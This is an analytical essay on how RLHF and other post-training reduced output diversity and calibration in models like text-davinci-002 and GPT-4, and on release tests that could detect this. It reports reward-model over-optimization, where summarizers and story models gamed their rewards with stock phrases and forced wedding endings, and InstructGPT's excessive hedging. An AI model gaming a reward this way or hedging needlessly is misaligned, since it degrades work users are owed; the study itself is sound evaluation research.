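In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using much the same RLHF method that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. They wrote that a KL penalty kept the summaries similar to those the reward model had learned to judge and discouraged the summarizing model from "collapsing to a single mode". When OpenAI introduced the penalty in the InstructGPT paper, it mentioned only the danger of optimizing too hard for the reward model.

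Stiennon and colleagues trained models with different KL penalties to see how much optimization was too much. Labelers compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. A little optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model tended to give the highest scores to the summaries that people liked least.

An appendix contains eight summaries from one of the over-optimized models. The posts cover different subjects, including a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a wish to learn gymnastics, but all eight summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting", the abbreviation "pls" and some form of the made-up word "thoghtwise". Four also use "postponees" as a verb. The researchers observed that the summaries were poor and full of oddities but still gave the rough gist of each post.

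This model was an extreme case. Its KL divergence from the supervised model was about 250, which means that a typical summary was around 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely under the trained model as under the supervised one. For comparison, another way to optimize for a reward is to draw N summaries from the supervised model and keep the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence is then

ln N − (N − 1)/N

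which is only about 6.6 when N is 2,048. Anyone who read a single summary from the over-optimized model would have known that something was wrong. Text-davinci-002's answers were fluent, and a reader had to see several before the repetition became obvious.

One of the paper's subtler hints about models with ordinary amounts of training involves ROUGE, a score based on how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. On Reddit posts, the RLHF models scored slightly lower than the supervised models at a temperature of zero, but better than them at higher temperatures. We would expect this if RLHF had concentrated the model's probabilities, because raising the temperature would then change its output less. Stiennon and colleagues mention the result only in passing, and a general improvement in quality could also explain it.

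Labelers' agreement on pairs of summaries from the same model gives another hint. They agreed on the better summary about 71% of the time when a supervised model had written both, but only 60% of the time when an RLHF model had. The RLHF model's summaries may have been more alike, or they may both have been good. The 60% figure also has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The final human evaluation could not show whether the models differed in output diversity, because the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of zero, which leaves almost no variety to compare. They chose this setting because it gave the best summaries.

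### The wedding parties

Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the summarization paper, told Janus about the model that steered stories toward wedding parties. Researchers had accidentally over-optimized it for positive sentiment while Christiano was at OpenAI. Its stories usually reached the wedding by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

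Christiano thought the reward came from a weak sentiment predictor that was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then earn the highest reward no matter how the story began. As far as he knew, OpenAI didn't investigate the behavior further.

The anecdote is weaker evidence than the printed summaries, because Janus retold it without a date, samples or counts, and the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. But in one respect it is closer to what users found in text-davinci-002, because a single story that ends with a wedding can be good, and the repetition is visible only across several stories.

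Both over-optimized models had learned from a reward. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which used no reward model or KL penalty, so researchers who thought of collapse as a risk of reinforcement learning may not have expected it in that model.

### Warnings in the InstructGPT paper

OpenAI had already noticed the kind of answer that janus later got to "Are bugs real?" *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists excessive hedging among InstructGPT's simple mistakes. The model sometimes replied that a question had no one answer, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began by saying there was no way to predict this accurately.

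OpenAI suspected that its own instructions were partly responsible for the stock reply. It had told labelers to reward humility about what the model knew, so they may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model could have learned the same preference. OpenAI recognized the reply as a mistake, but treated it as too much caution in individual answers. It did not report how often the model gave the same reply when asked the same question repeatedly.

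The paper's bias tests came closer to measuring a loss of diversity. OpenAI took pairs of sentences, such as a stereotypical one and its counterpart, and calculated the entropy of the model's choice between them. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT had lower entropy, meaning it preferred one sentence more strongly. OpenAI wrote that the instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs whether or not they were stereotypical.

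This was a sign of lower entropy in an RLHF model, but OpenAI found it in a bias test and interpreted it as a result about bias. The test also covered only a choice between two fixed sentences, so it could not measure how much the model's own answers varied.

### Three different failures

None of the published tests measured how much an ordinary InstructGPT model's answers to the same prompt differed. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI did not measure the mild, fluent kind of repetition that users later found. There is no public evidence that anyone at the company had noticed this repetition in text-davinci-002 before its release.

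OpenAI's researchers knew that a heavily optimized model could collapse into a template and that InstructGPT overused the "no one answer" reply, but neither observation led to a published test for repetition. Several researchers who wrote the 2020 summarization paper, including Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe, later worked on GPT-4, so not everyone who knew had left, though they may not have discussed the 2020 results when OpenAI planned its later tests.

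OpenAI had the right test for calibration, used it and published the result. In discussing that result, OpenAI mentions no attempt to restore the calibration, although Anthropic had described a simple temperature adjustment eight months earlier. Another test would not have changed this outcome, but a rule agreed in advance could have. The rule would have set how much calibration the model could lose before OpenAI had to restore it or explain why the loss was acceptable.

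When InstructGPT's benchmark scores dropped, OpenAI changed the training to recover them. It may have considered GPT-4's calibration loss less important because people using a chatbot don't see its token probabilities, but it has not explained why it treated the two problems differently.

### Was narrowing a defect or the goal?

Christiano argued that much of what janus had observed was intended. As he understood it, text-davinci-002 was meant to do what the user asked as well as possible, rather than imitate the range of things a person might have written. He wanted an unsure model to say "probably" every time instead of varying its answer, a point that also applies to GPT-4's calibration plot. He noted that people usually lower a base model's temperature to get more sensible answers, which causes its own problems, and thought it would be better if the model gave its best answer without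 that adjustment.

OpenAI sometimes wanted its models to be consistent, as with refusals, where few users would benefit from variety. In GPT-4's safety training, it used another model to check answers against written rules. With one of these rules, that model could tell a refusal "in the desired style" from an evasive or rambling one.

But Christiano listed several exceptions to his own argument. Variety is useful when a user will choose among several answers. It also helps when a program has a model solve a problem several times and takes the most common result, because identical attempts add no information. People who want plausible continuations of ordinary text are worse off with the fine-tuned model, even if they ask it to continue the text. He also doubted that text-davinci-002 was capable enough to say "probably" whenever it should, and expected it to say "yes" every time instead.

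Christiano therefore thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model and gradually improve the fine-tuned one until few people outside research needed the base model. He considered the difficulty of learning to answer randomly a limitation of the training method that OpenAI should want to fix. But he thought it reasonable for the company to prioritize that work against other alignment problems by how often customers cared.

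His defense works well for factual questions that have one best answer, but it doesn't excuse the stock reply about bugs, which OpenAI would have counted as a mistake, or a die that lands on six 73% of the time. He had also left OpenAI by then and was giving his own account of the model's purpose, so his comments don't show that the company had considered the loss of variety and accepted it.

It is hard to say how often customers cared whether answers varied. More than half of the prompts in OpenAI's sample asked for generated text or brainstorming, but not all of those users needed several different answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes an example prompt that asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A labeler can see whether the five ideas in one answer differ, but not whether the next user will get the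 same five.

Customers cannot see this either, so their complaints are a poor guide to how much priority to give it. Another commenter saw a related problem in how OpenAI chose the strength of the KL penalty for WebGPT, a model that answers questions using web pages. OpenAI had compared settings by having people evaluate the factual quality of the answers. The commenter thought OpenAI might have chosen a setting that kept more of the model's original variety if it had shown people three story ideas from each model.

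OpenAI's internal test records are not public, so it is unknown whether anyone there compared repeated answers from text-davinci-002 before its release, or whether customers had complained about those answers. The records might also show when OpenAI made the GPT-4 calibration plot and whether the people who approved the release discussed it.

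## Which test would have caught the loss of diversity?

OpenAI could have caught much of the repetition in text-davinci-002 by drawing about twenty answers to each of a few hundred prompts, counting how often two answers to the same prompt matched, and comparing the result with the base model's. This would have quickly exposed the random numbers the model chose too often, and probably its stock answers to questions too. ChatGPT's rhyming poems and the repeated endings of text-davinci-002's greentexts are harder to catch, because a tester has to suspect a problem with verse or endings before measuring it.

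Tests of this kind are rare. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from two conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that over 90% judged models on a single answer or the best of several.

### The protocol

1. Choose about 200 prompts that have many acceptable answers, and about 50 factual prompts with one right answer as a control.
2. Before sampling, write down how large a drop in variety on the open prompts would hold up the release.
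3. Draw 20 answers to every prompt from the base model and from the model after each stage of post-training, all at temperature 1 and with the same length limit.
4. Score each answer for quality and set aside the unacceptable ones.
5. Measure how much the remaining answers to each prompt differ, and compare the result with the base model's.
6. Have people read the answers side by side wherever variety has fallen past the limit.

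NoveltyBench is a good example of how to choose open prompts. Its researchers wrote 100 prompts across four categories: random choices, such as a die roll; factual questions with many right answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa; creative writing; and matters of opinion. They took another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Because a few users had supplied a large share of those conversations, many of them about anime, the researchers limited the number of prompts from each internet address. They then used GPT-4o to select prompts that allowed varied answers, and its choices matched human labels on 85 of the 100 prompts they checked. OpenAI could have done the same with its customers' prompts in 2022, using human labelers instead of GPT-4o.

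The factual control keeps a model from passing just because post-training made all its answers more random. Such a model would give varied answers to the open prompts, but it would also name several different cities when asked for the capital of France.

Each answer must come from a fresh request, because separate users don't see each other's answers. In NoveltyBench, three leading models roughly matched the variety of a group of people when their earlier answers were kept in the conversation and they were asked for a different one. A tester who sampled that way would miss the loss of diversity.

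Testing after each stage shows which part of the training to change. The sampling temperature also matters, because a lower temperature narrows the base model's answers and can hide part of the later loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6, although the recommended setting for their base model was 1.0.

### Counting matches among random numbers

Random numbers need no judgment about meaning, because two answers either match or they don't. If pᵢ is the probability of number i, two independent samples match with probability

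C = Σ pᵢ²

Twenty samples form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. When all 101 integers from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the probability C that two samples match is 1/101, so about 1.9 pairs match on average. If one integer has probability 0.3 and the others share the remaining 0.7 equally, C is 0.3² + 100 × 0.007², or about 0.095, and about 18 pairs match on average.

The number of matches varies from one set of samples to the next, so the limit should be higher than a fair model's average. A limit of seven matches would flag a fair model less than 1% of the time and the model with the 30% favorite about 86% of the time. With ten prompts of this kind, the test would be very unlikely to miss the second model.

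The favorites that janus found had probabilities of about 10% to 70%. At 70%, about 93 of the 190 pairs from twenty samples would match. At 10%, only 3.4 would match, so a test with twenty samples would usually miss the effect. With 100 samples, about 49 of the 4,950 pairs would match if the model were fair, and about 90 would match if it had a 10% favorite.

Counting matches also works better than estimating entropy when samples are few. Twenty samples contain at most 20 different numbers, so the effective number of answers calculated from their entropy cannot exceed 20, even for a fair draw from 101 numbers. The share of matching pairs has no such bias, since on average it equals C.

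Karouzos and colleagues report an effective number based on entropy, while Skobelev and colleagues use 1/C, the number of equally likely answers that would match as often. The two can differ a great deal, so a developer has to choose one before setting a limit. For the model with the 30% favorite, the effective number is 46 by entropy and 10.5 by 1/C, because C is calculated from squared probabilities, which give more weight to the favorite.

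For longer answers, a similarity score from 0 to 1 can replace the exact match. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the match rates of two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A developer who trains with a KL penalty already tracks this divergence but still needs the test, because the bound is useful only when the divergence is small. At a divergence of 0.01, the match rate can change by at most 0.1. At 1 or more, the bound doesn't limit the change, and choosing the best of 16 samples can produce a divergence of 1.8.

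### Why compare with the base model?

Comparing a model's random numbers with a uniform distribution would wrongly attribute the base model's existing biases to post-training. Suppose the base model gives 42 a probability of 15% and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. Twenty samples would then contain about 5.6 matching pairs on average, three times as many as under a uniform distribution. The comparison would show this excess even if post-training had left the probabilities unchanged.

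A developer may also want to know whether the model is fair, and the uniform distribution is the right standard for that. But it can't be used for stories, because nobody can list every acceptable story or say how likely each should be.

The comparison needs the true base model, which for text-davinci-002 was code-davinci-002, not davinci.

*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, objects that a similar comparison, between a chatbot's output and ordinary web text, would mostly detect a loss of diversity that developers want, since the purpose of post-training is to stop the model from acting like a base model. A base model asked for a poem may instead write a forum thread about poetry, which adds variety the user didn't ask for.

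The objection is a good reason to discard unacceptable answers before measuring variety. The developer can also put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the base model answers the question, as long as every model gets the same examples. The base model may still need more attempts to produce 20 acceptable answers.

The prompt format can also distort the comparison. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, gave the base model of OLMo-2-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, plain prompts but used a chat template for its post-trained versions. Their results therefore combine the effects of training and format. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study that found chat templates reduce diversity. Running the post-trained models with and without the template would separate the two effects. Comparing formats would have been worthwhile in 2022, when text-davinci-002 gave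 fairly even random numbers in a Python session but not in a chat.

A model's answers can also be compared with people's. Eight of the NoveltyBench researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so the researchers expected answers from the general population to be more varied. Comparing a model with people shows whether users would get more variety by asking other people. The base model is a more useful reference for a release decision about post-training, because comparing against it shows what post-training changed.

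### Ways to measure variety in longer text

Two stories almost never match word for word, so a tester needs another way to measure how similar they are. Every available measure misses some kinds of repetition.

**Token entropy** is easy for a developer to calculate because the developer has all the model's probabilities. It works well for a random number, which takes only a token or two, but in a long answer it can miss content that is repeated in different words. The result also depends on which tokens the tester measures, since one uncertain word can determine the rest of the answer.

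**Distinct n-grams** measure how varied the wording is. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the score is the number of distinct n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. "The dog barked" and "The dog slept" contain four two-word sequences, three of them distinct, so they score 0.75. Longer texts repeat more phrases by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues used a version that corrects for length.

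On this measure, a paraphrase can score as well as a new idea. The measure can also make a varied model look repetitive, because one long answer that keeps repeating a phrase lowers the score for the whole set.

**Embedding distance** is meant to measure differences in meaning. The tester represents each answer as a vector (a list of numbers), and answers with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine of the angle between pairs of vectors. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 1 if the answers are unrelated.

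The result depends on the embedding model, and OpenAI's did not work for the researchers at Conjecture. A tester should first check that the embeddings place paraphrases close together and different answers far apart for the prompts used.

**The Vendi score** turns the same similarities into an effective number of answers. For K answers, the tester makes a table of the similarity between every two answers, divides it by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues, which here are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the answers cluster. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues, the score is

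exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.4. The score falls from 2 when the similarity is 0 to 1 when the similarity is 1. It is easier to interpret than an average distance, but any faults in the embeddings also affect it. Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

**Entailment-based diversity** measures whether answers make different claims. A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the first probability and the second. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly contradict one another.

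Contradictory nonsense therefore gets a high score. These classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the two answers sentence by sentence, in order. An extra opening sentence in one answer would misalign every comparison after it.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the results for PRISM, a set of prompts that includes many contested questions. Of the tests in the Olmo 3 comparison, it is therefore one of the closest to "Are bugs real?"

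| Measure | Base model | Final Think model | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, corrected for length | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Vendi score (out of 16) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Entailment-based diversity | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The embeddings show that post-training removed more than three-quarters of the variety, but a developer who looked only at wording would conclude that post-training had tripled it. The entailment score hardly changed for the Think model, whose answers still contradicted one another on average. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these answers expressed different views or were just inconsistent.

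### Asking whether a second answer would help

NoveltyBench counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same story.

The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The program goes through a model's ten answers in order. It compares each answer with one member of every existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none matches. The score is the number of groups.

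The researchers first tried ready-made measures of overlapping wording and similar meaning, but those agreed less well with their labels than this classifier did. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on 100 held-out pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

Such errors add up when a program makes many comparisons. Suppose a model gives ten different answers, and the classifier wrongly matches a pair 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the program will find only about seven groups. The comparison with the base model is still useful if the errors are equally common for both models, which a tester should check with human labels. If the program instead measured the share of all pairs that match, the result would not depend on the order of the answers.

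### Using a language model to spot patterns

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require defining similarity in advance. They give a base model several answers to the same prompt, one after another. If the answers share a pattern, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict.

The measure combines two numbers. One is a, the number of bits per byte of text the base model needs to predict the last answer after reading the others, averaged over random orders. Random characters would also be hard to predict, so the researchers multiply a by a coherence term, C. If the answers need h bits per byte on average when the model reads each one alone, then

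C = 2^(−h) and score = C × a

Suppose h is 1, so C is 0.5. If the last answer takes 0.9 bits per byte to encode given the others, the score is 0.45. If the others make it easy to predict and it takes only 0.2, the score is 0.10.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the measure on four stages of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used 200 general instructions and the 100 hand-written NoveltyBench prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt at each stage. On the general instructions, the average score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33, 0.29 and 0.28 after the three later stages. On the NoveltyBench prompts, it fell from 0.48 to 0.37, 0.31 and 0.30. Most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, but the switch to a chat template happened at the same stage.

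The measure would not have caught the loss of diversity in random numbers, because those answers are too short. The researchers cut the answers to each prompt to the same length for a fair comparison, and dropped 111 of the 300 prompts because that length was under 50 bytes. The coherence term doesn't always work either. In one artificial test, a set of scrambled texts built on a few templates scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for a set of coherent texts with a few patterns.

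The new measure also did worse than embedding distance on a benchmark of human writing. Crowd workers wrote either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of one continuation, and each measure was used to tell the two kinds of set apart. On the three tasks in the full dataset, embedding distance was right 83% to 90% of the time, the new measure 72% to 85%, and distinct n-grams about 74%. The researchers chose the new measure's formula after seeing results on this benchmark, so its scores may be somewhat too high.

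For a release test, counting exact matches is enough for numbers and other short choices. Embeddings can screen longer answers, and people can judge the answers to prompts where the score drops. The pattern-based measure is worth adding because it may detect similarities of style that embeddings miss, though the OLMo-2 experiment doesn't show whether it does.

### When a drop is a false alarm

A model's answers can become less varied because fewer of them are bad. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a narrowing of the good answers by measuring variety among correct answers alone. In the Olmo 3 models, the drop in bad answers explained nearly all of the lost variety on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but little of it on precise instructions.

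The filtered figures are also biased, because a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model rarely did this on HumanEval, so its figure comes from a small and probably easier set of problems. The developer should compare the two models on the problems that both solved.

Stories and opinions have no answer key, so labelers would have to decide which answers are acceptable. They should set a low standard, because keeping only the best answers would repeat the selection that may have narrowed the model's outputs in training.

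NoveltyBench combines quality and variety in one score. It imagines a user who looks at an answer and asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing. With k answers, the score is

[(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same excellent answer ten times, with a quality of 9, scores 2.0. A model that gives ten different answers with a quality of 6 scores 6.0. If the user never asks for a second answer, the repetitive model wins by 9 to 6.

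A single score that combines quality and variety can also miss a loss of variety, because higher quality can offset it. The quality ratings come from a reward model, which may rate typical answers higher for the same reasons that people do. A release test should therefore report quality and variety separately.

For some prompts, there is no agreed target for how varied the answers should be. One person asked several times for the best car will probably repeat the same answer, while a group of people will name many cars. The NoveltyBench researchers leave open which of these a model should resemble. A developer can decide this for each prompt before the test, so that nobody can excuse a drop in diversity afterward by saying that consistency was the aim.

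For reasoning problems, a developer can check more directly whether lost variety matters by taking the most common of several answers and measuring how much this improves accuracy. On one set of algebra problems, two Olmo 3 models each got about 49% right on a single attempt. Karouzos and colleagues report that taking the most common of 16 answers added about 15 percentage points for the model whose correct solutions were more varied and about 7 for the other.

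### What would the protocol have found in 2022?

The protocol would easily have caught the model's preference for the number 97, provided that it included a few requests for random choices. Janus also found that when the model simulated a die, it rolled a six more than 73% of the time. Two such rolls would match at least 54% of the time, compared with 17% for a fair die. The prompts would have to use the question-and-answer or chat formats that customers used, because the model would probably have passed in the Python session.

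The protocol would probably also have caught the stock answers to "Are bugs real?" The model gave its two stock answers about 50% and 36% of the time, so two samples would agree in meaning about 38% of the time, or in 72 of 190 pairs. But a question with only two obvious answers produces many matches even without a loss of diversity, so the result would depend on how often the base model's acceptable answers matched.

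Comparing outputs across prompts would have been stronger evidence. The model gave almost the same text for another question, "Are AIs real?", and testing one prompt at a time can't show that. The developer can count how often each long phrase appears in answers to unrelated questions and compare the counts with the base model's. Distinct n-grams are useful here because the fault is repeated wording. The same check would have found "negatively effecting" in the over-optimized summaries of 2020.

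The protocol might well have missed the greentexts. A set of 200 prompts would be unlikely to include a 4chan story about a chatbot's lawyer. Even if it had, text-davinci-002 might have passed the comparison with the base model, because characters often left in davinci's versions of the story too.

*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* suggests a way to automate part of the search that janus did by hand. A model completes many different openings, and other language models then try to match each ending to its opening. If the stories all end in similar ways, the matches will be correct little more often than chance, which is 5% for 20 stories. The test would also catch the wedding parties. The essay reports no results from it.

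Several of the measures would have missed the rhyming poems that appeared in ChatGPT. Ten poems about different subjects can be far apart in meaning and still all have four-line rhyming stanzas. NoveltyBench deliberately ignores most differences of style, so it would count them as ten different answers. A program could easily compare the share of rhyming poems before and after post-training, but someone would first have to think of counting rhymes.

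The protocol would have worked better on ChatGPT's jokes. Twenty samples would contain about six matching pairs even if the 25 jokes that made up over 90% of its output were equally common.

A fixed test can therefore catch repetition that its prompts and measures cover, while curious users can follow up on oddities that nobody planned to measure. A developer could get some of the same benefit by giving a few writers early access to both the base model and the new one, with a tool that shows many continuations side by side. The developer can then add any new patterns the writers find to the fixed test for the next release.

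### How much would it cost?

With 250 prompts, 20 answers per prompt and four versions of the model, the protocol needs 20,000 answers. Replacing unacceptable answers from the base model might add several thousand more. At 200 words each, the 20,000 answers total four million words.

University researchers have run much larger tests. Karouzos and colleagues drew roughly 1.5 million answers to about 7,500 prompts. Khoriaty and colleagues collected 12,000 answers in all, and NoveltyBench uses 11,000 per model.

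Human time costs more, but the automatic scores reduce how much the test needs. If labelers checked ten pairs of answers for each of the 50 prompts with the largest drops, they would read 500 pairs, about a tenth of the number in OpenAI's preference test of GPT-4. Rating the quality of all 20,000 answers by hand would take far longer, so the developer would have to rate a sample or use a reward model and check some of its scores.

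Several of the measures are newer than text-davinci-002, including the Vendi score, the NoveltyBench classifier and the pattern-based score. But distinct n-grams date from 2016, a widely used sentence-embedding method dates from 2019, and counting identical numbers requires no special method.

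## Which test would have caught the loss of calibration?

OpenAI's two reliability diagrams were enough to catch GPT-4's loss of calibration, but they could not show which stage of training caused it, whether it extended to answers in the model's own words, or how easily OpenAI could have repaired it. To answer these questions before a release, a developer needs to test checkpoints from more stages of training, ask more kinds of questions and calculate more than one score. The developer also needs to set a limit beforehand on how much calibration the model can lose, since OpenAI measured the loss and released GPT-4 anyway.

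### The base model and every checkpoint

The developer should put the same questions to the base model and to a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows a Llama 3.1 model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and counts the model's high-confidence errors. The rate reached 3.83% after the last stage, 13.7 times the base model's rate (about 0.3%) and 37% higher than the rate after DPO (about 2.8%). Most of the increase therefore came before the final stage, and a developer who tested only the finished model might have changed the wrong part of training.

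How well confidence separates good answers from bad ones can also change within a stage. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures this on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The result fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the fine-tuning data to the next. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the result for average token probability rose from 0.06 before fine-tuning to 0.36 after one pass, and was 0.35 at the end. For another confidence score on the same models, it fell from 0.09 to −0.04 and then to −0.24, which is worse than chance. A developer who tracked only one of these scores could have concluded that fine-tuning helped or that it did harm, depending on the score.

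As in the diversity test, the developer should control for the prompt by running the post-trained model both with the base model's prompt and in the chat format that users see.

### Confidence in the answers users get

The developer should measure token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples and verbalized confidence separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* recommends that every evaluation state which kind of confidence it tests.

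*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures on the same models. The table gives the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on three sets of free-response questions.

| Source of confidence | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.107 | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.297 | 0.248 | 0.444 | 0.553 |
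| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.409 | 0.244 | 0.493 | 0.465 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.269 | 0.360 |

A developer who measured only token probabilities on MMLU would have reported an error of 0.107, although the error on two of the free-form sets was more than four times as large. Token probabilities were the most reliable measure on MMLU, but verbalized confidence was the most reliable on Natural Questions and SQuAD.

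Average token probability is a crude measure for free-form answers. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence in which nine tokens are almost certain and the tenth, the name of a city, has a probability of 40%. The average is 94%, although the city is the only word that matters. Averaging can't explain all of the error, since the other measures also did badly on the harder sets. A better release test would sample repeatedly and group the answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did.

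When a model reasons before it answers, its confidence can be reliable at one point and not at another. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning, but afterward its confidence separated correct from incorrect reasoning more clearly. In a model trained by on-policy distillation, where a teacher model guides a student on the student's own outputs, discarding low-confidence answers made the results worse. The developer should therefore measure confidence at the point where the product will use it. For example, a product that decides in advance which questions to send to a person needs good calibration before the reasoning starts.

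### Why ECE is not enough

*JUCAL* (2026) describes an easy way to get an ECE of zero by replacing the model's confidence on every question with its average accuracy. The confidence is then the same for every answer, so it can't show which ones are wrong. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that other calibration measures share this problem. On every calibration measure known before that paper, a forecaster who always gives the average rate does at least as well as one who gives the true probability of each event.

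Two other scores can expose this trick. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. AUC, short for "area under the curve" and also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

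Suppose three models answer the same 100 two-option questions and get the same 78 right. Model A is always 78% confident. Model B is 90% confident on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 60% confident on the other 40, of which it gets 24 right. Model C is overconfident, with 98.8% confidence on the same 60 questions and 69.2% on the other 40.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
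| A, always 78% | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| B, calibrated and informative | 0 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| C, overconfident but informative | 0.090 | 0.158 | 0.71 |

ECE alone makes A look as good as B and better than C. The Brier score puts A last, because it combines calibration with how well the confidence sorts the answers. If every answer in a bin has the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

Σ_b (n_b / N) × (confidence in b − accuracy in b)² + Σ_b (n_b / N) × accuracy in b × (1 − accuracy in b)

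The first sum is zero for a calibrated model. The second is smaller when the model separates questions it nearly always gets right from those it often gets wrong. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends reporting the whole score together with its calibration part. In its experiments, a trivial method of adjusting confidence beat the others on every measure of calibration alone but made squared error and log-loss much worse.

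Even the Brier score can improve while a model's stated confidence becomes less informative about individual answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning for verbalized confidence improved both ECE and the Brier score while AUC got worse. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their average accuracy, which outweighed the lost information. AUC is the same for B and C, so it cannot detect overconfidence. It is also hard to compare between models that get different questions wrong, so a small change in AUC after training may reflect a change in the mistakes. A release test should report all three scores, along with accuracy.

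### How many answers are enough?

If a model's true accuracy in a bin is p and the bin contains n answers, the accuracy the developer measures has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a bin holds 100 answers and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 percentage points. The measured accuracy will usually fall between 72% and 88%, so a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy in one bin is weak evidence of miscalibration. The standard error falls to 2 points with 400 answers and to 1 point with 1,600.

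ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps whatever their direction, so these errors do not cancel out. If ten bins each have 100 answers and an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03. With 1,000 answers per bin, its ECE would be about 0.01.

The developer can estimate this effect by simulation. For each question, a program marks the answer right with a probability equal to the model's confidence, then calculates ECE from these simulated results. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of scores that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. To compare two checkpoints, the developer can repeatedly draw random sets of questions from the test and recalculate the difference in scores, using the same questions for both checkpoints in each draw.

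Estimating confidence from agreement among samples adds another source of error. If the model would give an answer 80% of the time, that answer's share of 50 samples has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Testing four versions of a model on 1,000 questions, with 50 samples per question, takes 200,000 answers. That is ten times as many as the diversity test described earlier, but most can be a few words long.

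### What temperature scaling reveals

In the example above, model C differs from B only in scale. Dividing C's token scores by 2 turns its 98.8% into 90% and its 69.2% into 60%. Temperature scaling means choosing this divisor, the temperature, by fitting it to questions with known answers. It repairs the scale and helps show what kind of damage training has done.

The developer fits one temperature on some of the questions, tests it on held-out questions from several tasks, and compares AUC with the base model's. If that temperature restores calibration on every task and AUC hasn't fallen, training has mostly changed the scale of the model's confidence. If AUC hasn't fallen but each task needs its own temperature, the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it did before. If AUC has fallen, training has damaged the ranking of the answers, and rescaling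 will not repair it.

AUC is necessary here because a high temperature can make a model look well calibrated just by evening out its probabilities, as Cox, Xu and colleagues warn in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025).

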